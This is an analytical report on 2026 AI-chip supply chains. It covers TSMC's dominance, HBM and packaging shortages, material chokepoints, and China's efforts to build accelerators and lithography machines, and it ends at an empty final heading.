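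New foundries struggle to break in because they need a large volume of orders to learn, and they have trouble getting orders until they have learned. Moving a chip to a new foundry's process takes years, and Stratechery points out that a designer who tries it risks delays and product failures to save a small part of what a system costs. The foundry has to pay for the fab in advance and loses nearly all of that money if the customers don't come. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* puts the cost of some fabs at more than $30 billion. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) notes that two large foundries, Taiwan's UMC and America's GlobalFoundries, decided not to compete at the leading edge.

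### Market shares, and why the figures disagree

TSMC earned 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, almost $40.2 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report, puts Taiwan's share of the foundry market at more than 78%. TSMC, UMC and the two smaller Taiwanese companies in TrendForce's top ten have about that share combined, so the government figure probably covers everything Taiwanese companies make, including abroad.

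These shares cover all nodes, old and new. For advanced chips alone, the most common figures are 92%, 90% and 62%. The 92% goes back to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), an American trade group. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024) is an update the association produced with Boston Consulting Group. Many outlets, including Taiwan News, use 90%. The 62% comes from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study of war scenarios.

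| Figure | Share of what | Whose share |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (Semiconductor Industry Association) | Capacity below 10 nm, as of 2021 | Fabs in Taiwan |
| 69% (Varadarajan and colleagues) | Capacity below 10 nm in 2022 | Fabs in Taiwan |
| 62% (Bloomberg Economics) | Capacity for cutting-edge logic chips in 2024 | Fabs in Taiwan |
| About 90% (Taiwan News) | Production of chips at 5 nm or below | TSMC, wherever its fabs are |

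Logic chips are processors, as opposed to memory. All the figures in the table leave memory out or nearly so, but otherwise they measure different things. A fab's capacity is what it could make, while production is what it does make, and TSMC's fabs are fuller than its rivals'. The 90% also belongs to a company and the others to an island. (Another 90% in circulation has nothing to do with making processors: it is one company's share of advanced packaging.)

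Across the three capacity figures, Taiwan's share drops from 92% to 62% in a few years. Some of that drop is real, since companies have added capacity elsewhere, but some of it probably comes from differences in counting. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. In TrendForce's numbers for 2023, as published by Business Wire, Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16 nm and below, but almost 80% at 7 nm and below. The second number is about ten points higher than the one Varadarajan and colleagues give for nearly the same nodes a year earlier, so analysts can disagree by that much even when measuring much the same thing.

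The 62% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of all advanced logic capacity the world would lose if it lost Taiwan, but it is too low for AI. Much of the remaining capacity belongs to Samsung and Intel, which use it largely for their own phone and PC processors, and no one could quickly switch it to Nvidia's designs. The German broadcaster DW puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI at more than 90%. Taiwan's share is somewhat lower because TSMC now makes some of these chips in Arizona.

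Taiwan's share of chip-making capacity below 10 nm should keep falling if companies build what they have announced. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast in 2024 that by 2032 Taiwan would have 47% of this capacity and the United States 28%.

### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus in late 2026

By launch date, TSMC has lost its lead in 2 nm-class chips to Intel and Samsung, but both companies were making chips of their own design, and a company can launch its own product with yields that an outside customer would not accept. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Intel's was Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor. TSMC booked its first 2 nm revenue in the second quarter.

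Samsung is the only other foundry with substantial business from outside customers at advanced nodes. It has won new orders, including for the base layer of HBM stacks. Its foundry revenue grew 1.8% in the second quarter to $3.26 billion, but TSMC's grew 12.1%, so Samsung's market share fell.

Intel has the machines and a working process but few outside customers. It does not appear in TrendForce's top ten, where the tenth company had revenue of $432 million for the quarter, so other firms presumably pay Intel less than that to make their chips. Intel has said it needs a large external customer to earn an acceptable return on its investment.

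Rapidus, a Japanese startup with government backing, is further behind. It is trying to make 2 nm chips at a new site in Hokkaido without having made an earlier generation. manishklach lists it as having an EUV machine on a pilot line. Rapidus has no phone or PC business of its own whose chips could fill the fab while it learns, so it needs outside customers from the start.

The chip shortage gives all three their best chance in years to win customers. TSMC's 5, 4 and 3 nm lines are fully booked, and it has good reason not to build too much, because an empty fab costs nearly as much as a full one. Stratechery argues that only competition would make TSMC invest faster, so the big cloud companies should pay to make Samsung or Intel a real alternative, even if their chips are worse at first. This would also help protect the cloud companies against a war over Taiwan. But a designer that signed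 up today would need years to get a chip working on the new process, so a large shift of AI chips away from TSMC is unlikely before the end of the decade.

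## Can memory, packaging or materials hold up production too?

A processor die from TSMC must be packaged with memory to become an accelerator, and every step uses gases, chemicals and minerals. A shortage of memory, packaging or any of these materials can hold up production, but how badly and for how long varies widely.

### Four tests for a chokepoint

Losing an input does the most damage when:

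- few suppliers make it,
- a substitute takes years to build,
- buyers hold little of it in stock, and
- each chip needs very little of it.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares (at most 10,000), measures how concentrated the suppliers are. In the last quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57% of the HBM market, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The index was therefore:

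*57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174*

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.4, so the market was as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. But the index counts companies separately even when a single war or earthquake could disrupt several of them. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and treating them as a single supplier with 79% of the market raises the index to 6,682.

An outage stops production only once stocks run out. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before US export controls closed that market, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). At eight stacks each, that is enough for 875,000 accelerators.

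The fourth test singles out minor inputs because, as Akimitsu points out, their price hardly matters, so only a physical shortage could stop production. Suppose a mineral accounts for 0.01% of the cost of a chip. If its price went up tenfold, the chip would cost about 0.09% more, and the chipmaker would readily pay. But if the mineral were unavailable, a few missing kilograms could hold up a lot of chips.

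I think this test is weaker than it looks, though, because chipmakers can cheaply stockpile an input they need in tiny amounts and can outbid nearly every other user for whatever remains on the market. Such an input poses the greatest risk when it is hard to store or when chipmakers are already its main customers.

### How memory makers build HBM

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer makes thousands of vertical holes in each memory die and fills them with metal to carry signals. It grinds the dies thinner than a human hair and bonds 8, 12 or 16 of them on top of a base die, which exchanges data with the processor. A stack of the current HBM3E has a data path 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

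Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of 12 dies each, so 96 memory dies surround its two processor dies. A fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If 2% of layers failed during stacking (an assumed rate), 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks would survive.

HBM also uses a lot of fab capacity. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, partly because the vertical connections take up space on the die. Both products come from the same fabs, so making more HBM means making less memory for servers, PCs and phones.

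Chip designers' demand for HBM has risen fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon increased their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. In the second half of 2025, those four companies used nearly all the world's HBM. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52% of their chips' component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

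HBM fails the fourth test because doubling its price would raise the component cost of an average accelerator by 63%. It still holds up production because no one can stockpile years of supply at such large volumes, and new memory fabs take years to build.

A company that already makes DRAM can gain HBM market share faster than that. Samsung's share rose from 15% in the second quarter of 2025 to 33% a year later, and the index fell to about 3,900. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Samsung was already the world's largest memory maker when it began catching up, so its progress is weak evidence of how long a newcomer would need. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, still makes very little HBM.

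### The memory shortage of 2026

The shortage began with HBM and then spread to ordinary memory. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that memory prices rose 80–90% in that quarter. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, using Counterpoint's data, reports that by the third quarter global DRAM revenue had risen 369% from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price must therefore have more than quadrupled.

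HBM revenue nearly doubled over the same year, but revenue from the DDR memory used in servers and PCs rose 500%. Counterpoint's explanation, 凤凰网 reports, is that AI agents need more CPUs to run their tools and software, and those CPUs need ordinary memory. Cloud companies used to install four GPUs for every CPU and now install about two. In Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks, each CPU has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

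Fabs cannot respond quickly. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) gives the estimates below in thousands of wafers a month. All were forecasts when published in June.

| DRAM maker | Capacity at end of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 90 |
| Micron | 385 | 90 | 115 |
| CXMT | 350 | 70 | 80 |
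| Total | 2,050 | 270 | 395 |

These four would add about 13% to their capacity in 2027 and 17% in 2028. Better processes also get more memory out of each wafer, but AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Wang and colleagues expect DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and a low to mid-teens percentage in 2027.

They also point out that ordinary DRAM now earns higher margins than HBM, which gives memory makers a reason to use fewer wafers for accelerator memory. AI companies will probably have to pay more to keep their share. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines.

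Price rises for ordinary DRAM should slow. TrendForce forecasts an increase of 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 and smaller ones in each quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, the 2027 forecasts amount to a rise of 8–31% over the year. One reason is that long-term contracts now cap the price of about half the DRAM customers buy, as 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. Prices are still forecast to rise, however, and most of the big new fabs will not produce anything until 2028.

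Spending on memory may crowd out other hardware. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending grows 50%. On those figures, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9%. That seems inconsistent with TSMC's order book, so I suspect the 68% is too high. Even if memory's share were much smaller, a dollar of AI investment would buy noticeably less compute than it did in 2025.

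### Advanced packaging

Packaging is more concentrated than HBM, with an index of 8,100, because TSMC does about 90% of it. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging was the main limit on AI chip production, and the four big designers were using almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity.

TSMC got past that limit fairly quickly. Its CoWoS lines could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, according to figures that Epoch AI collected from industry analysts. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gives a target of 140,000 for the end of 2026. No one has expanded leading-edge wafer production nearly this fast. TSMC's overall capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year.

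Packaging is easier to expand because its wiring is far coarser than a processor's, so it does not need EUV machines or a thousand processing steps. The packaging shortage eased before the HBM shortage, even though the concentration index rates packaging as twice as concentrated, so the index is misleading here if read alone.

The shortage of CoWoS packaging has not ended. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that capacity was still short. Nvidia has reserved about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of the year's expected output, so smaller chip designers may face a much larger shortage than the average.

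The location of packaging plants is a bigger worry than their capacity. Chips that TSMC makes in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to the Live in the Future blog post *TSMC Makes 3.65 Million AI Chip Modules a Year*. TSMC does not publish how many it sends there. Until packaging plants open in Arizona, an American fab adds little to the number of accelerators the United States could finish without Taiwan.

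### Materials

Some of the materials behind a chip come from one country or even one town.

| Input | Use | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Light-sensitive coating for lithography | Japanese companies, with most of the market |
| Silicon wafers | The base for the circuits | Five companies with 90%, led by two in Japan |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Spruce Pine, a town in North Carolina |
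| Insulating film | Separates wiring layers in the substrate, the small circuit board under a chip | Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Keeps the substrate from warping | Nittobo, in Japan |
| Neon | Fills most of the laser in a DUV machine | Ukraine before 2022; China and others since |
| Helium | Cools wafers during processing | The United States and Qatar |
| Gallium | Power chips, radio chips and lasers | China, with 99% of new production |
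| Germanium | Optical fiber and some transistors | China |

The wafer and gallium share figures come from Akimitsu. If five companies split 90% of the wafer market equally, the index would be 1,620, so wafer supply may be much less concentrated than HBM supply.

Most of these inputs have not had a serious supply disruption. Several have, and chip production held up better than the concentration of suppliers would suggest.

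Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped work within weeks. Prices soared, but the big chipmakers kept their fabs running on stockpiles, recycled gas and neon from other countries. They had prepared after a milder disruption in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and neon prices rose several-fold.

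In September 2024 Hurricane Helene shut both quartz operations in Spruce Pine. Production restarted within weeks, and wafer makers had enough quartz in stock to cover the gap. The closure was too short to be a good test of how much they depend on the town.

Japan tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, during a political dispute. Korean companies found other suppliers or made more of the chemicals themselves, and Samsung and SK Hynix did not have to close their fabs. But Japan only slowed exports and kept approving photoresist shipments. Photoresist keeps for only months, so a complete and lasting ban would be far more dangerous.

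Helium is even harder to store, because liquid helium slowly boils away in its containers. Qatar produces roughly 30% of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas and ships it through the Strait of Hormuz, which made that supply vulnerable to the 2026 Gulf war. TSMC's revenue in dollars still rose 16% between the second and third quarters, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report of the company's October earnings call. Revenue is a rough guide to output because it also reflects prices, but a severe helium shortage at the fabs would probably have shown up in it. Chipmakers can usually outbid other buyers of helium, so those buyers tend to bear the shortage.

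The glass cloth shortage has a different cause. Demand for large AI packages outgrew Nittobo's capacity, without any loss of existing supply. Chipmakers are already the main buyers of the best grades, so they cannot easily get more by outbidding other industries.

### China's mineral controls

China has used materials as leverage more than any other country. It began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, after which the price of gallium outside China rose sharply. In 2025 it extended licensing to several rare earths and to tungsten, which chipmakers use in wiring. China produces 79% of the world's tungsten.

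Beijing suspended the gallium and germanium ban in November 2025 after a trade truce with Washington. The suspension lasts only until November 27, 2026, and exports still require a license, so a buyer who has one today can't count on having one next year.

Gallium has an index of 9,804, almost the maximum, but its importance to AI is easy to exaggerate. The processor and memory dies in an accelerator are silicon. A data center needs gallium mostly for lasers in its optical links and for some of its power supplies, and engineers have alternatives for at least some of these uses.

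China's position also has little to do with geology. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminum, and existing refineries can recover it by adding equipment. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all made gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. China could cut its prices again as soon as new producers opened, so they would probably need a government to guarantee a price or buy their output. World production is only about 909 tonnes a year, which makes a large stockpile affordable.

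### The tightest input keeps changing

Packaging limited AI chip production the most at the start of 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took its place later that year. Advanced processor wafers were less of a constraint because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 12% of them in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and could outbid phone and PC companies for more.

That room is running out. If the four companies' wafer use grew 2.5-fold a year and total supply stood still, they would need 30% of it in 2026, 75% in 2027 and more than all of it in 2028. Better chip designs get more compute from each wafer, so the companies should reach that limit later. But the newest accelerators are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm process at once, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* already names 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. TechSoda still ranks HBM as the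 main constraint. Both could be right, since a designer with plenty of memory under contract may be short of wafers while a competitor is short of memory.

The number of accelerators a company can finish is limited by whichever input runs out first. Suppose a company has enough processor dies for 100 accelerators, enough HBM for 80 and enough packaging for 90. It can finish 80, and another packaging line would not raise output. Enough HBM for 20 more would raise output by only 10, because packaging would then be the limit.

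A government that wants more compute can't rely on building just one kind of factory. A new fab helps only if memory and packaging grow with it and the country's own chip designers can get the extra supply.

Cutting off a rival is simpler in one respect, because completely losing any essential input stops production. A partial cut can have no effect. In the example, the company could lose a ninth of its packaging without making fewer chips, because it had that much to spare. A partial cut must exceed the rival's spare supply and outlast its stocks, and it becomes less effective once the rival builds a substitute. A blockade planned around packaging at the end of 2023 would have been based on outdated figures two years later, when TSMC's capacity was almost five times as large.

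The next big increase in capacity may come in 2028. TSMC has about 25 building projects under way, including an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan that should start volume production in the first half of that year, and the main new memory fabs are due around the same time. Until then, TSMC expects supply to get tighter, with 2027 worse than 2026, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Chip-making equipment is also scarce, so the processor and memory fabs planned for 2028 will compete for some of the same machines.

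## How far can China build its own chip supply?

Like side B in the earlier example, China is trying to build up chip production after other countries cut off its best suppliers. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and the United States stopped exports of HBM at the end of 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because China makes more chips today than it could alone. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project, and its companies have filled other gaps with stockpiles, smuggling and intermediaries.

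### SMIC's 7 nm lines

SMIC is China's only 7 nm-class foundry. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and forecast 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TSMC's target for its 3 nm process alone is 165,000 a month. Huawei is also building its own fabs and working with SMIC on the process, so China's total could be higher.

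SMIC has no trouble selling what it makes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised prices. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% coming from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. These figures cover all nodes, old and new, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

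SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC is improving its processes too, so the twofold gap should last until at least 2030. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found that the N+3 chip was denser than its predecessors but much less efficient than foreign rivals (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

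SMIC doesn't publish its yields. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of SMIC's phone processors work. At 137 mm² each, that implies about 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that defect density, an 800 mm² accelerator die would have a yield of only 12%.

That probably explains an odd feature of Huawei's newest accelerator. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the assumed defect density, the smaller die has a yield of 35%, against 18% for the larger one. Huawei gave up performance to get more working chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, a 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. (The 910C cannot do 8-bit arithmetic natively, so its rating uses 16-bit speed and the comparison is a rough one.)

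SMIC's production cycle is also slow, reportedly taking about eight months compared with about three at TSMC, presumably in part because a fab without EUV needs extra exposures. A slow line can still have a high output, but it needs more unfinished wafers in progress, and engineers wait longer to learn whether a change worked. If they had to wait for finished wafers, they could try three successive fixes in two years at SMIC, compared with eight at TSMC.

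### Why memory runs out first

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Huawei designs these chips, but much of its recent output used processor dies and memory made abroad. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in the months before the US banned HBM exports to China.

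That stockpile should run out in 2026. To estimate this year's production, Epoch AI works out how many accelerators each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
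| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI publishes the unit estimates and the total compute, and the split in the last column is calculated from its performance figures. The smuggling estimates are speculative because they come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, converted to amounts of memory using an assumed price. However, the overall count matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

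Nvidia should make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with combined compute of 23 million H100e. Huawei's compute output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges. On these estimates, Huawei's output rises about 1.7-fold from 2025, more slowly than world production, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year.

A shortage of processor wafers doesn't explain the low output. At the defect density assumed above, a wafer yields about 50 working dies for the Ascend 950. The 1.07 million 950s in the table need 2.14 million dies, or about 3,600 wafers a month, which is 6% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Even if only one die in ten worked, the 950s would take about a fifth of that capacity.

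By contrast, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate problem for China than chip design. This may well be true for Huawei's competitors, because Huawei's phones also need SMIC's wafers. At the same defect density, processors for 50 million phones would take about 13,000 wafers a month, over three times as many as this year's Ascend 950s. A smaller designer may therefore be unable to get wafers even though SMIC could make many more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for.

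High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce because CXMT started making it late. CXMT was using only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, when Huawei could still draw on stockpiles of foreign memory. Its main business is ordinary DRAM, which, unlike HBM, needs no stacking.

Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make if Chinese HBM were its only memory. The calculation has four steps:

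1. Take SemiAnalysis' estimates of the wafers CXMT will devote to HBM: 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Add a tenth as much for XMC, a smaller memory maker.
2. Give Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it, and all of XMC's.
3. Allow for yields and for a lag of five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator.
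4. Divide the memory among the chips on Huawei's roadmap and convert them to H100e.

Huawei's estimated output is about 120,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026 and around 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output, modeled the same way from its share of world HBM, approaches 100 million H100e in 2028, so Huawei would make about 1% as much. Even at the extremes of the estimated ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

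The 1% figure understates what China could make alone because it leaves out the 950PR. This year's 950PRs use memory that China can make, and including them raises the domestic total to about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The 950PR can fetch data from memory only 40% as fast as the 950DT, which is tolerable for processing prompts but a serious handicap for generating answers. Huawei's published roadmap has no successor with such slow memory, but Huawei could design one if HBM stayed scarce.

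In the earlier race between two sides, B started out making 3 units of compute a year, close to Huawei's 2025 output, which relied on foreign parts. With only Chinese HBM, B would start at about 0.6 units a year and reach about 5 in year three. If its output then doubled every year, B would overtake A in year six instead of year four. Losing foreign parts would delay B by about two years, but only if A gets no new chips.

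### What would limit Huawei next

The gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's has two parts, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimates gives:

*2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200*

*2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100*

CXMT's expansion would shrink the memory gap a lot by 2028, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of the gain. The factor of nine is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its 2028 chips will have. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, with 3.2% of Nvidia's total in 2028.

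Huawei could put more processor silicon beside each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and SMIC would need more lithography machines. So as Chinese HBM became plentiful, the constraint would move from memory to processor wafers. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, only 12–18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

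Smuggling would have to happen on an implausible scale to change this. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028, the memory would cost over $40 billion and bring Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system joins 8,192 accelerators, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. The two numbers are not directly comparable because any chip in Nvidia's rack can reach any other at full speed, whereas distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that may become congested. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well its system works.

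Weak software also lowers the performance users get from Huawei's chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to CFR, an American think tank, DeepSeek's researchers found that an Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an Nvidia H100. Its rating on paper is 80%. But the shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to improve the software, and they may share more of what they learn with Huawei than American labs would with a supplier.

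In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this made its 2026 phone processor 54% denser. Large chips are much harder to stack, because both dies have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. With the yields assumed above, about half the pairs of phone dies would be good, but only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies. A maker can test dies before bonding them to avoid wasting good dies on bad ones, but the bad dies still use up wafers. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips on a far denser process in 2028.

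### A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia

Satellite images offer some evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of memory supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Huawei campus near Hohhot and estimates its computing power from cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time. The first building was operating by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100e. By August 2026 the campus had reached 81,000 H100e, drawing 170 megawatts, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

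Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. The 7% compares two sites rather than two countries, and many of China's accelerators are made by Nvidia and located elsewhere.

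Epoch AI projects that the campus will expand to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, up 74%, while the power for its chips more than doubles to 351 megawatts. The last building in the projection will use Ascend 950s and would deliver about 40% less compute per megawatt than the campus does now. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate this lower efficiency better than most countries could.

DeepSeek reportedly plans a site in the same region with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). That would be about 81,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has today, and would use half the 950DTs that Huawei can probably make in 2026.

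### The first Chinese immersion machines

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines from ASML, and export controls now prevent it from buying new ones. It can increase output from the machines it has, but a large expansion would need Chinese-made machines.

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), carried by The Straits Times. Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has absorbed engineers from two older lithography companies: SMEE, which the state has backed since 2002, and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. It planned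 to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027 for the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five, but Reuters expected deliveries later in the year.

Five machines is less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML delivers in a typical year, but the small number is not the main problem. If each Chinese machine printed 110 wafers an hour, a third of the speed of ASML's best, and ran 70% of the time, five could handle about 8,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, assuming 34 lithography steps per wafer. That is more than twice the number needed for this year's Ascend 950s. Twenty machines could handle about 33,000, over half of SMIC's advanced capacity.

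This calculation assumes that the machines are good enough for 7 nm work, which no public evidence confirms. They reportedly make 28 nm-class chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with repeated exposures. ASML's best immersion machines align repeated exposures to within 2.5 nm, but nobody has published a figure for Aishengna's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design behind Aishengna's machines to an ASML model from 2008. The first machines are going to fabs for testing, not for volume production.

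Many critical components in China's domestic immersion DUV machines come from Japan, and late deliveries from Japanese suppliers limited this year's output to about five machines. Chinese companies also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use (James, 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*).

China has done much better with other equipment. Chinese suppliers' share of the equipment that the country's fabs buy rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, and in etching and thin-film deposition it has passed 40%. Naura, which makes both kinds of tool, is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. In lithography the share is 18%, and most of those machines are for packaging and older nodes.

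### An EUV prototype and a dim lamp

Chinese engineers have also produced EUV light, but they have not made chips with it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its builders took parts from old ASML machines and bought others secondhand through intermediaries. Former ASML employees worked on it, and people on the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without them. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

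In October 2026 a startup, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Staff at its stand said that 90% of it was Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away (Wallstreetcn, *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*). Its power was 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), compared with about 600 watts for ASML's production sources.

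Each exposure needs a fixed amount of light, so a source with a fortieth of the power takes 40 times as long. If exposure took up all of its time, a machine that prints 195 wafers an hour would print about five with the weaker source. That is enough for experiments but far too slow for a commercial fab. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method. Either group would still need to keep its source running reliably for months, and someone would have to make the mirrors and the rest of the machine.

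### When Chinese machines might be ready

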